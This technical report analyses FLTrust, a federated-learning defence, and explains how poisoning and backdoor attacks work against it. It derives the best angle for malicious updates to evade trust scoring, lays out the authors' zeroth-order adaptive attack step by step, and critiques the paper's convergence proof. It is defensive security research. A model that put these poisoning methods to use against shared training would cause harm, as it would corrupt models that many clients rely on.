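# Adaptive attacks on FLTrust and trust scores based on a server's root data

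## How does FLTrust decide which updates to trust?

FLTrust is a defence for federated learning, in which many devices train a shared machine-learning model while their data stay on the devices. It is meant to protect the model when an attacker controls some of those devices. Cao, Fang and colleagues proposed it in *FLTrust* (2020) and presented it at the NDSS security conference in 2021. The server that runs the training collects a small clean dataset and trains on it alongside the devices to produce its own update. It then weights each device's update by how closely its direction matches that of the server's update. An attacker who knows this rule can shape updates to suit it, which security researchers call an adaptive attack. A defence must withstand such attacks to be of much use.

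### One round of training

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced federated learning with phones in mind. The photos people take and the messages they type make good training data, but much of this data is too private to upload, so federated learning trains the model on people's devices. In each round, the server sends the current global model to the participating devices, called clients. Each client trains the model further on its own data and sends back only the resulting change. The server then combines the changes and applies the result to the global model. Google has used the method for next-word prediction on its Gboard keyboard, and a group of pharmaceutical companies has used it for drug discovery.

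The update a client sends is a vector that lists how much each of the model's parameters changed during local training. Parameters are the numbers that make up the model, and one of the small image networks in the experiments by McMahan and colleagues has 1,663,370 of them. The update's direction is the proportions in which it changes the parameters, and its length is the overall size of the change.

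Honest updates differ from one another, sometimes a lot, because clients have different data. One person's phone holds that person's photos and writing, which are not a representative sample of everyone's. Such data is usually called non-IID, short for "not independent and identically distributed". It makes malicious updates harder for any defence to identify, because a client whose update looks odd may be honest but have unusual data.

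The standard way to combine updates is the one McMahan and colleagues proposed, FedAvg, which takes a plain average weighted by how much data each client holds. With gᵢ for the update of client i, |Dᵢ| for the number of its training examples and N for the total over all clients, the server computes

g = (|D₁|·g₁ + … + |Dₙ|·gₙ) / N

Averaging works well when every client is honest, but Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single dishonest client can make the average equal any vector it chooses. Suppose 100 clients have equal weight and an attacker who controls one of them wants the average to equal U. The attacker's client sends 100·U minus the sum of the other 99 updates. When the server adds everything up, the honest updates cancel, and dividing by 100 leaves exactly U. The attacker must know what the other clients sent to do this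 exactly, but even without that knowledge it can multiply its own update by 100 to undo the dilution from averaging.

### Two aims and four standard attacks

An untargeted attack aims to give the model a high error rate on ordinary inputs. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) suggests that a firm might plausibly sabotage a competitor this way. Other attackers want a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that makes the model give an output they chose when a trigger is present, while leaving its ordinary accuracy intact. For example, an image classifier could label every car with a racing stripe as a bird. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018), which gives this example, reports that one malicious client in one round was enough to bring a shared model using plain averaging to 100% accuracy on the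 backdoor task.

The first defences compared clients with one another. Krum, proposed by Blanchard and colleagues, keeps only the update with the smallest total squared distance to its nearest neighbours. Trimmed mean treats each parameter separately, drops the largest and smallest values and averages the rest, while the median rule takes the middle value. All three can miss malicious updates that stay within the normal spread among honest clients. Fang and colleagues exploited this weakness. With 20 malicious clients out of 100, they raised the error rate of a digit classifier under Krum from 0.11 to 0.75, and the attacker needed to see only the data and models of its own 20 clients.

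Two of the four attacks that recur in tests of FLTrust come from that work. In the Krum attack, malicious clients send nearly identical updates that oppose the model's normal direction of change, going as far as they can while Krum still selects one of them. In the Trim attack, which targets trimmed mean and median, they send a value for each parameter just beyond the honest clients' extremes, in the direction opposite to the one the parameter would have moved. In the simpler label-flipping attack, malicious clients train as instructed but on wrong labels. With ten classes numbered 0 to 9, label l becomes 9 − l, so a 3 is labeled as a 6. The Scaling attack, which follows Bagdasaryan and colleagues, plants a backdoor. Malicious clients add to their data examples that contain a trigger and have the attacker's label. They then train and multiply the update by a large factor, which Cao and colleagues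 set to the number of clients.

### The scoring rule, step by step

Cao and colleagues argued that earlier rules failed because the server had no trusted reference for judging updates. As far as the server knows, every client could be malicious, so it has no secure basis for comparing clients with one another. FLTrust gives the server a reference that no client can alter.

The service provider first gathers the root dataset, a small set of examples free of poisoning. Most of the tests in the FLTrust paper used 100 examples. The provider can pay people to label digits, or ask its employees to type on the keyboard whose suggestions it wants to improve. Sometimes it already has suitable data. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, trained a sketch classifier centrally before moving to federated learning, so they could draw a root dataset of 1,000 images, 100 for each class,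 from the central training data.

Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) accept in *XFED* that a trusted root dataset can help against poisoning, but argue that it breaks a basic rule of federated learning, which forbids the server to store client data. This objection applies only if the root examples come from clients, and they need not. A stronger objection is that the protection depends on how closely the provider's examples resemble the clients' data. McMahan and colleagues recommended federated learning for tasks where data from real devices are better than the substitutes a data centre can easily get. The provider's own examples are therefore likely to resemble the clients' data least on the tasks where federated learning is most useful.

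In each round the server runs on the root dataset the same training procedure that the clients run on theirs, with the same number of steps and the same learning rate. The result is the root update, g₀. The server then compares every client's update with it by cosine similarity:

cᵢ = ⟨gᵢ, g₀⟩ / (‖gᵢ‖ · ‖g₀‖)

The angle brackets denote the inner product (the sum of the two vectors' entry-by-entry products), and the double bars denote length. The value is 1 when the two updates point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Length cancels out, so the value depends only on direction. FLTrust uses it to give little weight to clients that try to move the model in a direction that training on the clean data would not.

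Next the server sets negative values to zero, and what remains is the trust score:

TSᵢ = max(cᵢ, 0)

This clipping discards every update that points against the root update. Without it, these updates would enter the average with negative weights and damage the result.

The trust score does nothing about size, so a client could still point roughly the right way and send an enormous update, as in the Scaling attack. The server therefore rescales every update to the length of the root update:

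ḡᵢ = (‖g₀‖ / ‖gᵢ‖) · gᵢ

Finally it takes the average of the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score. This aggregate update moves the global model w, with a learning rate α that sets the size of the step:

g = (TS₁·ḡ₁ + … + TSₙ·ḡₙ) / (TS₁ + … + TSₙ)

w ← w + α·g

Since the weights are never negative and add up to one, the aggregate update cannot be longer than the root update. A client can't gain influence by sending a larger update, which removes the weakness that Blanchard and colleagues found in plain averaging. Versions of the rule without clipping or without rescaling did worse in Cao and colleagues' own tests.

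Rescaling shrinks long updates and stretches short ones, so an update a thousandth as long as g₀ is stretched to the length of g₀ before it enters the average. Cao and colleagues did this on purpose, because they thought that short updates more often come from benign clients and that enlarging them helps reduce the influence of malicious ones. That may be true for attackers who rely on large updates, but an attacker who knows the rule gains nothing from a long update and loses nothing with a short one, so it only has to choose the update's direction.

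The server averages the clients' updates, not the root update g₀. It uses g₀ only to score those updates and set their length. Cao and colleagues considered including g₀ as one more client with a trust score of 1, but they worried that an update from so few examples, possibly unlike the clients' data, would outweigh the benign clients' updates. If every client is malicious, the average contains only malicious updates, and Perifanis and Pavlidis found that FLTrust gave no protection in that case. If every score is zero, the formula divides by zero, so a working system needs a separate rule for such a round.

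The server also divides each trust score by the sum of all the scores, so a client's weight depends on how the other clients score. A client with a score of 0.1 has very little weight if the others score 0.9, but an equal share if they also score 0.1. Any positive score carries some weight. The server keeps no record of scores between rounds, so a client that scored zero in one round is scored afresh in the next. Because the weights depend only on the direction of each update, a client with ten times as much data as another gets no extra weight, unlike in FedAvg.

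FLTrust can score updates only if the server sees each one separately. Bagdasaryan and colleagues pointed out that federated systems often use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that keeps individual updates private by showing the server only their sum. The scoring rule as Cao and colleagues wrote it cannot be applied in such a system.

### An example with three clients

A model with two parameters can illustrate the rule. The numbers in this example do not come from the FLTrust paper. The root update is (1, 0), an arrow of length 1 pointing right. Three clients send the updates (0.8, 0.6), (−1, 0) and (3, 4).

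| Client's update | Length | Cosine similarity | Trust score | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| (−1, 0) | 1 | −1 | 0 | (−1, 0) |
| (3, 4) | 5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.8) |

The trust scores add up to 1.4, so the aggregate update is

[0.8·(0.8, 0.6) + 0.6·(0.6, 0.8)] / 1.4 ≈ (0.71, 0.69)

A plain average of the same three updates would be about (0.93, 1.53), nearly 1.8 times as long as the root update. The third client would contribute 1.33 of the 1.53 in the second coordinate, where the root update is zero. Under FLTrust, that contribution falls to 0.34, and the second client, whose update points directly opposite the root update, has no effect.

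The third client still contributes 0.34 of sideways movement, which is half of the total and as much as the first client contributes. Without the third client, the aggregate update would have been (0.8, 0.6), about 37 degrees off the root update. With it, the aggregate is about 44 degrees off. The large size of the client's update gave it no advantage, since sending (0.03, 0.04) would have had the same effect. The server also can't determine from the update whether the client is malicious, because a benign client with unusual data could send the same vector.

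The example also shows why clipping matters. With unclipped scores of 0.8, −1 and 0.6, the denominator would shrink to 0.4 and the aggregate update would be (5, 2.4), more than five times as long as the root update. Negative scores can nearly cancel positive ones in the denominator, and dividing by a number close to zero can make the aggregate very large even though each update has been rescaled.

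### What the attacker controls and knows

Cao and colleagues assume an attacker who controls some of the clients, either real devices it has taken over or fake ones it has added. These malicious clients may send any vector in any round. According to Bagdasaryan and colleagues, an attacker who controls a device can alter its local data and training procedure, edit the trained parameters before submitting them, and change its approach from round to round. The attacker does not control the server or the training of benign clients, and FLTrust also requires that it has not tampered with the root dataset. Fang and colleagues further assumed that fewer than half the clients are malicious, because they attacked rules that rely on a majority. FLTrust does not depend on a majority in the same way, because it takes its reference from the server.

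The attacker's knowledge varies far more between experiments, and this affects how their results should be read. At the low end, Mouri and colleagues study malware that works alone on each device. It has access to that device's data, its training code and the global models it has received, but not to the server's rule or what other clients send. They consider this the realistic case because an attacker who needs a fifth of a million-device system would otherwise have to coordinate some 200,000 machines unnoticed.

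Most earlier attacks assume partial knowledge, in which the attacker sees the data and updates of all the clients it controls and can use their honest updates to estimate what the benign clients are sending. An attacker with full knowledge doesn't need to estimate, because it sees every client's data and update in every round, as well as the aggregation rule. Fang and colleagues conceded that full knowledge has limited applicability in practice, since federated learning is meant to keep data separate, and they used it to put an upper bound on the threat. Knowing the aggregation rule is a much more realistic assumption, because a provider may well publish it for transparency.

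For the adaptive attack on their own defence, Cao and colleagues also gave the attacker the direction and length of the root update, along with every client's cosine similarity to it. This assumption favours the attacker, because the server computes the root update itself and has no need to send it to anyone. An attacker outside the server would have to guess it from the global models and whatever data the attacker holds.

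## How far can a malicious update stray and still score well?

Cosine similarity measures only what fraction of an update's length lies along the root update, and the sender chooses the rest. The small image network of McMahan and colleagues has 1,663,370 parameters, which leaves 1,663,369 independent directions at right angles to the root update. An update that strays by a given angle gets the same FLTrust score whichever of these directions it strays in.

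The further an update turns away from the root update, the lower its trust score and the less weight it gets in the average. An attacker therefore has to balance how far the update turns against how much weight it keeps, and the best balance has a simple form. The derivation below is original to this report. It assumes the best possible conditions for the defence, so any deviation it shows to be possible remains possible even when the server has done everything right.

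### The best angle for an attacker

Suppose the root update is perfect. It points exactly where training on the full, clean data would point, so the root angle (the angle between those two directions) is zero. Take its length as the unit of measurement. FLTrust rescales every update to this length, and a malicious update of length 1 then splits into two parts:

- a part c along the root update
- a part √(1 − c²) across it

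The component of the update along the root update's direction, c, is also the update's cosine similarity and therefore its trust score. If c = 1, the malicious update points in the same direction as the root update and does no harm. If c = 0, it is perpendicular to the root update and the server ignores it.

Now let m malicious clients all send this same update, and let S be the sum of the benign clients' trust scores. The malicious clients hold a share mc / (mc + S) of all the trust. Multiplying that share by the sideways part of their update gives the distance by which they shift the aggregate update:

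sideways push = m·c·√(1 − c²) / (m·c + S)

This leaves out the parts of the benign clients' updates that are perpendicular to the root update, assuming they cancel out. That is reasonable for a perfect root update, because such an update represents what the benign clients' data have in common.

To find the best c, take the logarithm of the push and set its derivative to zero:

1/c − c/(1 − c²) − m/(m·c + S) = 0

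The first and last terms combine into S / (c·(m·c + S)), and multiplying out leaves a cubic equation:

m·c³ + 2·S·c² − S = 0

If there are few attackers, the first term hardly matters and the equation reduces to 2c² = 1, so c is about 0.71 and the best malicious update is at 45 degrees to the root update. As the number of attackers grows relative to S, the best c falls, because they already hold much of the trust and can give some up for a more sideways direction.

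Sending identical updates is also the best the malicious clients can do as a group. Because c·√(1 − c²) is a concave function of c, splitting a given total of trust evenly gives the largest push. FLTrust doesn't compare clients with one another, so it can't detect 20 identical updates as a defence that did might.

The table shows the equation's results for 100 clients, assuming that every benign client has the same cosine similarity to the root update. The last column gives the aggregate update's movement along the root update, which is the useful part of its movement.

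| Malicious clients | Benign clients | Benign cosine | Best c | Malicious share of trust | Sideways push | Forward movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 0.6 | 0.66 | 22% | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 80 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 43% | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| 60 | 40 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 58% | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 60 | 40 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 77% | 0.69 | 0.38 |

In the first case S is 80 × 0.6 = 48. The 20 malicious clients make up a fifth of the total, receive slightly more than a fifth of the trust, and turn the aggregate update about 15 degrees away from the root update. In the second case S is only 16, and the same 20 clients turn the aggregate by about 43 degrees.

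The benign clients' sideways parts won't cancel perfectly. If they point in independent random directions, the remainder in the first two cases is roughly 0.06 to 0.07 times the length of the root update. This remainder changes direction from round to round and mostly averages out over training, but the attacker can push in the same direction every round.

An attacker doesn't need to know S to do well. If it ignores the equation and always aims at 45 degrees, it gets 99% of the best possible push in the first case and 97% in the second. It does need to know the direction of the root update, and the derivation assumes that it does.

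### Why low benign scores help the attacker

The main difference between the first two rows of the table is that the benign clients agree less with the root update in the second. The attackers also score slightly lower there, but their push on the global update more than doubles because a client's weight depends on its score relative to everyone else's. In the second row, each malicious client carries three times the weight of a benign one.

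When benign cosines are low, FLTrust's trust weighting can give attackers more sideways influence than a plain average would. If the server rescaled all updates to the root update's length and averaged them equally, 20 malicious clients out of 100 could push the result sideways by at most 0.20 of that length. Under FLTrust, they can push it by up to 0.16 when benign cosines are 0.6 and 0.34 when benign cosines are 0.2. The two methods break even at a benign cosine of about 0.45.

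In the extreme case where every benign client scores zero in a round, a malicious client with a score of 0.01 controls the whole aggregate update.

The answer therefore depends heavily on how large benign cosines are in realistic training. *FoggyTrust* (2026), which proposes a hierarchical version of the rule, says that when clients' data differ, the root dataset may not represent all of them, and that FLTrust does nothing to correct for this. That description doesn't include a measurement of the problem.

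*An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) measures a related quantity, the cosine similarity between benign clients' updates in training without any attack, rather than their similarity to a root update. The results depend heavily on how much local training the clients do. With FedSGD, where each client computes and sends a single gradient, the cosines varied widely and a considerable number were negative, whether or not the clients' data followed the same distribution. With FedAvg, where clients take several steps before reporting, the updates pointed in almost identical directions when the data were evenly distributed, but were less similar on non-IID data.

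A simple model, also derived for this report, relates these pairwise cosines to the cosines with the root update that FLTrust uses. It assumes that each benign update is a common part plus independent noise, and that the perfect root update points along the common part. A benign client's cosine with the root update is then the square root of its cosine with another benign client. A cosine of 0.6 with the root update corresponds to a pairwise cosine of 0.36, and a cosine of 0.2 to a pairwise cosine of 0.04. In a neural network with very many parameters, independent noise would rarely turn a pairwise cosine of 0.36 negative. The many negative pairs under FedSGD therefore suggest agreement closer to the second row of the table than to the first, at least for the clients involved.

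Scores on real servers will be lower than this model predicts, because a root update computed from a small dataset is also noisy. If the root dataset resembles a typical client's dataset, the root update behaves like one more client's update, and the pairwise cosines predict the scores better than the model does.

Under the same model, benign scores fall as training goes on. As the global model approaches an optimum, the common part of the clients' updates shrinks towards zero, while the differences between individual clients' data remain. The cosine is 0.6 when the noise is about 1.3 times as long as the common part, and 0.2 when it is 4.9 times as long. An attacker's share of trust could therefore rise late in training even if its behaviour doesn't change. If the root update is accurate, it gets shorter too, so a push that is larger relative to the root update may not be larger in absolute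 terms.

### What the rule does secure

Sideways influence is not the same as control, and FLTrust does deny the attacker something important. Each rescaled update contributes its cosine cᵢ along the root update, with a weight proportional to the same cosine. The aggregate update's forward movement, again in units of the root update's length, is therefore

forward movement = (sum of cᵢ²) / (sum of cᵢ)

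with both sums running over the clients that have a positive score. Squares of positive numbers are positive, so the aggregate update never points against the root update, whatever the malicious clients send and however many of them there are. In a round where every score is zero, the implementation by Perifanis and Pavlidis applies the root update itself, which preserves the property.

An attacker could still try to make the forward movement as small as possible. Sending updates with a score near zero achieves nothing, because they carry no weight. Updates with a high score move the model the right way. In between lies a worst case. With m malicious clients, n benign clients and an average benign trust score of b (counting zeros), calculus gives a floor:

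forward movement ≥ 2·b / (1 + √(1 + m/n))

With 20 malicious and 80 benign clients, the floor is 0.94b, so the attackers can reduce the forward movement by at most about 6%. Even with 80 malicious and 20 benign clients, they can't reduce it below 0.62b.

Equal weighting gives no such protection. If benign updates have a cosine of 0.2 with the root update and 20 of 100 clients send its exact reverse, a plain average of the rescaled updates moves by 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.04 along the root update's direction, which is backwards. FLTrust gives those 20 updates a score of zero, so its weighted average still moves forward.

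In the table's second case, the attack increases the forward movement from 0.2 to 0.37. The malicious clients' updates follow the root update more closely than the benign clients' updates do, which earns them trust but also moves the model forward faster.

A sideways push, at right angles to the direction of steepest descent, changes the loss only through curvature. If the gradient of the loss changes at a rate of at most L and the learning rate is 1/L, the standard bound guarantees a decrease in loss proportional to the forward movement minus half the squared length of the aggregate update. With benign cosines of 0.6, that quantity is 0.42 without the attack and 0.41 with it. With benign cosines of 0.2, the attack raises it from 0.18 to 0.24. So as long as the root update is perfect, the largest possible sideways push barely slows training on the clean data, and may even help it.

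An attacker who only wants to raise the error rate would gain little from pushing the model sideways, perpendicular to the root update. But the sideways push can still move the model in directions that barely change the clean loss, as a backdoor requires. And when the root update is inaccurate, a direction perpendicular to it may be directly opposite to the one the full data would give.

### The convergence theorem in the FLTrust paper

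Cao and colleagues offer a mathematical guarantee as well as experiments. Their Theorem 1 is meant to show that the global model ends up close to the optimal one "for an arbitrary number of malicious clients". That would be a much stronger guarantee than the floor above, which weakens as the number of attackers grows.

The theorem makes three assumptions. First, the expected loss F (the average loss over the data distribution) is strongly convex, and its gradient changes at a rate of at most L. Strongly convex means that F curves upwards like a bowl, with a curvature of at least μ in every direction. The losses of neural networks do not have this shape. The ratio μ/L can't exceed 1, and it is small when the bowl is long and narrow. Second, the gradients of individual examples vary only by a limited amount. Third, every client's dataset and the root dataset are independent samples from the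 same distribution. The theorem also requires clients and the server to take just one training step per round.

Write w* for the optimal model and wᵗ for the global model after t rounds. The theorem states that, with high probability,

‖wᵗ − w*‖ ≤ (1 − ρ)ᵗ · ‖w⁰ − w*‖ + 12αΔ₁/ρ

where

1 − ρ = √(1 − μ²/(4L²)) + 2αL + 24αΔ₂

Here α is the learning rate, and Δ₁ and Δ₂ measure the error from using a limited root dataset, which shrinks as the dataset grows. The first term on the right is the initial distance multiplied by 1 − ρ once per round. If 1 − ρ is below 1, this term shrinks toward zero and the model settles within 12αΔ₁/ρ of the optimum. If it is above 1, the bound grows each round and so doesn't limit how far the model can end up from the optimum.

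The factor is always above 1. To see why, it helps to follow the proof.

#### Lemma 1 permits a complete reversal

With one training step per round, an update is a gradient with its sign flipped, so the proof treats the aggregate update g and the root update g₀ as gradients and compares them with the true gradient ∇F. Lemma 1 says how far the aggregate can be from the truth:

‖g − ∇F‖ ≤ 3·‖g₀ − ∇F‖ + 2·‖∇F‖

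The first term on the right side of Lemma 1's bound is the root update's own error, which vanishes when the root update is perfect. The second term remains, and it allows the aggregate to be wrong by twice the length of the correct gradient. An aggregate that was the exact opposite of the correct gradient would have an error of exactly that size, so the bound allows this outcome even though FLTrust's scoring rule makes it impossible.

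The proof uses almost none of the information in the trust scores. To bound the distance between g and g₀, Cao and colleagues note that every client in the average has a positive cosine with g₀, so the difference g − g₀ can be no longer than the sum g + g₀. They then bound the length of the sum by ‖g‖ + ‖g₀‖, which is at most 2·‖g₀‖. This argument uses only the sign of the cosines, not their size. Even the sign is unnecessary, because the triangle inequality bounds the difference by ‖g‖ + ‖g₀‖ directly. The lemma would therefore also hold for a rule that rescaled the updates without scoring them.

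#### The factor with the paper's step size

Lemma 2 shows that an exact gradient step with α = μ/(2L²) multiplies the distance to the optimum by at most √(1 − μ²/(4L²)), which is slightly below 1. This reduction has to offset all the errors.

Lemma 1's tolerance costs 2αL. With the same α, that is μ/L, and the factor becomes

√(1 − μ²/(4L²)) + μ/L + 24αΔ₂

Let x stand for μ/L. The square root of a number between 0 and 1 is at least as large as the number itself, so the first two terms add up to at least 1 + x − x²/4. Since x lies between 0 and 1, this is always more than 1. The first two terms add up to 1.87 for x = 1, the best-conditioned case, 1.099 for x = 0.1, and about 1.010 for x = 0.01. Over 100 rounds, a factor of 1.099 multiplies the initial distance by more than 12,000.

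A factor above 1 also makes ρ negative, which turns the theorem's second term negative. A model that started exactly at the optimum would then have to end up at a negative distance from it. The paper's long-run result requires |1 − ρ| < 1, which never holds with this step size.

#### No other step size helps

Perhaps Lemma 2 just made an unlucky choice of α. Its proof gives a formula for any step size, in which an exact gradient step multiplies the distance by at most √(1 − αμ + α²L²). Because L is at least as large as μ, this square root is never smaller than 1 − αμ/2. Adding Lemma 1's cost gives

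factor ≥ 1 − αμ/2 + 2αL ≥ 1 + 1.5·αL

which exceeds 1 for every positive α. A small step doesn't help, since it shrinks the progress and the permitted error in the same proportion, and the error is always the larger of the two.

The problem lies entirely in Lemma 1. A sharper Lemma 2 would not fix it either, because under these assumptions one cannot prove a contraction factor smaller than 1 − αμ for a gradient step, and the total would still be at least 1 + αL. An unlimited root dataset would remove Δ₁ and Δ₂ but not 2αL.

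*On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients* (Ajalloeian and Stich, 2020) analyzes how much error gradient descent can tolerate. For errors proportional to the true gradient, it uses the ratio of the error's squared length to the gradient's squared length. If this ratio stays below 1, gradient descent still reaches the optimum of a strongly convex loss, but more slowly. Showing that every step brings the model closer to the optimum, the approach the FLTrust proof takes, requires a ratio of at most μ/L in their analysis. Lemma 1 with a perfect root update allows a ratio of 4. Using the sign of the cosine properly would lower it to 2, which is still too large, so a working proof must also use the size of the cosines.

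#### What could be proved instead

The theorem gives no guarantee, but FLTrust may still work well. However, no proof can establish part of the claim, and a small example shows which part.

Suppose the loss is half the squared distance to the optimum, so that μ = L = 1, and the root update is perfect. The paper's step size is then α = 0.5. Suppose also that all the clients are malicious and send updates with a cosine of 0.1 to the root update, all leaning the same way. Relative to the root update's length, the aggregate update has a component of 0.1 along the root update and 0.995 perpendicular to it. The model's squared distance from the optimum changes by a factor of 1 − 2 × 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5² = 1.15 per round, so the model gets about 7% further away each round. One honest client among 1,000 malicious ones would not prevent this. A theorem that guarantees convergence at a fixed step size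 regardless of how many clients are malicious must therefore be false.

A weaker guarantee holds if we again assume a perfect root update. Let a be the lower bound on forward movement given earlier, 2b / (1 + √(1 + m/n)). If the server uses a learning rate of a/L, the standard analysis of gradient descent shows that each round multiplies the excess loss (the loss minus its minimum) by at most 1 − a²μ/L. The corresponding bound for exact gradient descent is 1 − μ/L, so the bound on the number of rounds needed to reach a given loss grows by a factor of about 1/a².

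| | Benign cosine 0.6 | Benign cosine 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.8 times as many rounds | 25 times as many rounds |
| 20 malicious, 80 benign clients | 3.1 times as many rounds | 28 times as many rounds |

The attackers cause little of the slowdown here. Most of it comes from the benign clients' disagreement with the root update, which shortens the aggregate update. A larger learning rate could recover some of the lost speed. The guarantee necessarily depends on the ratio of malicious to benign clients and on the benign scores, and the server knows neither.

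It also depends on the root update being perfect, and the theorem's own formulas suggest how demanding that is. The error term Δ₁ grows with the number of parameters d and shrinks with the number of root examples:

Δ₁ = σ₁·√(2·(d·log 6 + log(3/δ)) / |D₀|)

Here σ₁ describes the noise in one example's gradient, δ is the allowed probability of failure and |D₀| is the size of the root dataset. For a model with 1,663,370 parameters and 100 root examples, Δ₁ is about 244 times σ₁. Reducing Δ₁ to σ₁ would take roughly six million examples. This worst-case estimate covers every direction in parameter space at once, and actual errors are probably far smaller. But the theorem would still guarantee little for a large model with a small root dataset, even if the rest of the proof were sound.

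### Published comments and later guarantees

In *Trial and Trust*, Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2025) criticise the theorem for a different reason. Its third assumption gives all clients data from the same distribution, although clients' data usually differ in federated learning. This is a fair criticism of the theorem's relevance, but it does not affect the proof's arithmetic, and fixing the assumption would not bring the factor below 1. They also report an error in the convergence proof of Zeno, an earlier defence that also uses data held by the server.

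Their own method, BANT, does have a convergence theorem, and its way of scoring clients makes a proof easier to find. The server keeps a small dataset and measures the loss on it, which they call the trial function. For each client, the server calculates how much this loss would fall if it applied that client's update alone. In each round, it ignores clients whose updates would raise the loss. It weights the others by the size of the improvement, mixed with their weights from earlier rounds.

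A positive cosine shows only that an update would initially lower the trial function, the loss on the server's data. A long enough step can still raise it. BANT checks the trial function at the end of the step. When this function is convex, as BANT's first theorem assumes, the average of steps that each lower it also lowers it. Malicious clients can then slow training but can't reverse it on the server's data.

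The theorem requires only one reliably honest worker and allows clients' data to differ within limits. Its bound worsens in proportion to the ratio of all workers to honest ones. With one honest worker in 100, the term that shrinks during training is 100 times as large as with only honest workers. Theorem 1 in the FLTrust paper lacks this kind of dependence. Two errors in the bound remain even with more training. One comes from the differences between clients, and the other comes from the limited size of the server's dataset and falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of examples. None of this applies to FLTrust, because the method replaces the cosine with a different score.

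Guarantees for rules closer to FLTrust have been harder to obtain. *VFEFL* (2025) combines a server-held root dataset with encryption that hides individual clients' models, and its Theorem 4 also covers any number of malicious clients. The proof uses the same two facts as Lemma 1, the positive sign of the similarity and the equal lengths after rescaling, but applies them to whole models instead of updates. The theorem bounds the global model's long-run distance from the optimal model W* by 2·‖W*‖. A model with all parameters set to zero is only ‖W*‖ away from W*, so it satisfies this bound without any training.

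*Perfect Privacy for Discriminator-Based Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning* (Xia, Hofmeister and colleagues, 2025) presents two private training schemes based on FLTrust's idea. The schemes replace FLTrust's clipped cosine with a polynomial, because clients can compute polynomials on encoded data without revealing their updates. The paper states guarantees of resilience and convergence for these schemes, but the guarantees do not automatically apply to FLTrust because its score is different.

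## How did FLTrust's authors attack their own rule?

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust against the four standard attacks and an adaptive attack of their own. They built the adaptive attack using a general method for attacking aggregation rules that Fang and colleagues published the year before. Three of FLTrust's four authors had also worked on that method.

### A general method for attacking a rule

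In each round, the attacker first works out the aggregate update g that the server would compute if there were no attack. It then records only the sign of each entry in a vector s, with +1 for every parameter that would have increased and −1 for every parameter that would have decreased. Finally it chooses the malicious updates that maximise

s·(g − g′)

where g′ is the aggregate update under attack. Since g is fixed, this amounts to making s·g′ as small as possible, so that parameters move the opposite way from the way they would have gone. Suppose a model has two parameters and g is (0.3, −0.1). Then s is (1, −1) and s·g is 0.4. If the attack changes the aggregate update to (0.1, 0.2), s·g′ is −0.1 and the attacker has achieved a value of 0.5.

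Because s contains only signs, every parameter counts equally, however little it would have moved. Fang and colleagues also tried an objective that rewarded deviation in any direction. Both versions worked well against Krum, but the sign-based version did much better against trimmed mean and median. The method treats each round separately and relies on the deviations adding up over training.

The difficulty of the maximisation depends on the rule. Fang and colleagues solved it exactly for trimmed mean, and this solution is the Trim attack. For Krum, they considered only malicious models of the form "current global model minus λ·s", so they only had to find λ. They halved λ until Krum selected the malicious model.

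An attack that works on one rule can fail on another. In tests with a simple digit classifier, the Trim attack raised the error of trimmed mean from 0.12 to 0.25 but left Krum's at 0.14. A proper test of a new rule therefore has to optimise the attack again for that rule.

### Applying the method to FLTrust

FLTrust rescales every update, so the attacker only has to choose directions. Cao and colleagues therefore represent each update by a vector of length 1, written eᵢ for a benign client, e′ᵢ for a malicious one and e₀ for the root update. If the first m of n clients are malicious, the aggregate update under attack is

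g′ = ‖g₀‖ · (TS′₁·e′₁ + … + TS′ₘ·e′ₘ + TSₘ₊₁·eₘ₊₁ + … + TSₙ·eₙ) / (TS′₁ + … + TS′ₘ + TSₘ₊₁ + … + TSₙ)

Each malicious trust score TS′ᵢ is max(⟨e′ᵢ, e₀⟩, 0), so it depends on the direction the attacker picks. The paper's objective h is s·(g − g′) with this g′ substituted.

The attacker has full knowledge, including the root update. Stealing the root dataset would reveal less, because the server computes the root update each round from a new random batch of 32 of the 100 root examples (64 for CIFAR-10), and the attacker would not know which examples were in the batch.

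An attacker would normally maximise h by computing its gradient and moving the malicious updates along it. Cao and colleagues judged the gradient impractical to compute, so they estimated it with a zeroth-order method, which uses only values of the function. As Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning*, such a method evaluates the function at a point and again a short distance away in a random direction. The difference between the two values shows whether the function rises or falls in that direction, and how steeply.

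The attack, Algorithm 3 in the paper, runs as follows in every round of training:

1. Compute the Trim attack's update for each malicious client and scale it to length 1.
2. Take one malicious client and hold the others fixed. Draw a random vector u whose entries have mean 0 and variance 0.5.
3. Evaluate h at e′ᵢ and at e′ᵢ + γu, with γ = 0.005. Divide the difference by γ and multiply it by u to get the estimated gradient.
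4. Add 0.01 times this estimate to e′ᵢ and scale the result back to length 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 ten times, then go on to the next malicious client. Make ten passes over all of them.
6. Multiply each e′ᵢ by the length of the root update and send it.

Each malicious update therefore gets 100 adjustments per round. According to Cao and colleagues, these settings make the attack converge. The final step has no effect on FLTrust, which rescales the updates anyway, but it matters when the same updates go to a server with a different rule.

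### What the tests found

The tests used six datasets. Two come from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In MNIST-0.1 all clients have the same mix of digits, while in MNIST-0.5 half of each digit's images go to one group of ten clients. Three others also contain images: Fashion-MNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and CH-MNIST (tissue from patients with colorectal cancer). HAR contains smartphone sensor readings from 30 people, used to recognise activities such as walking or sitting.

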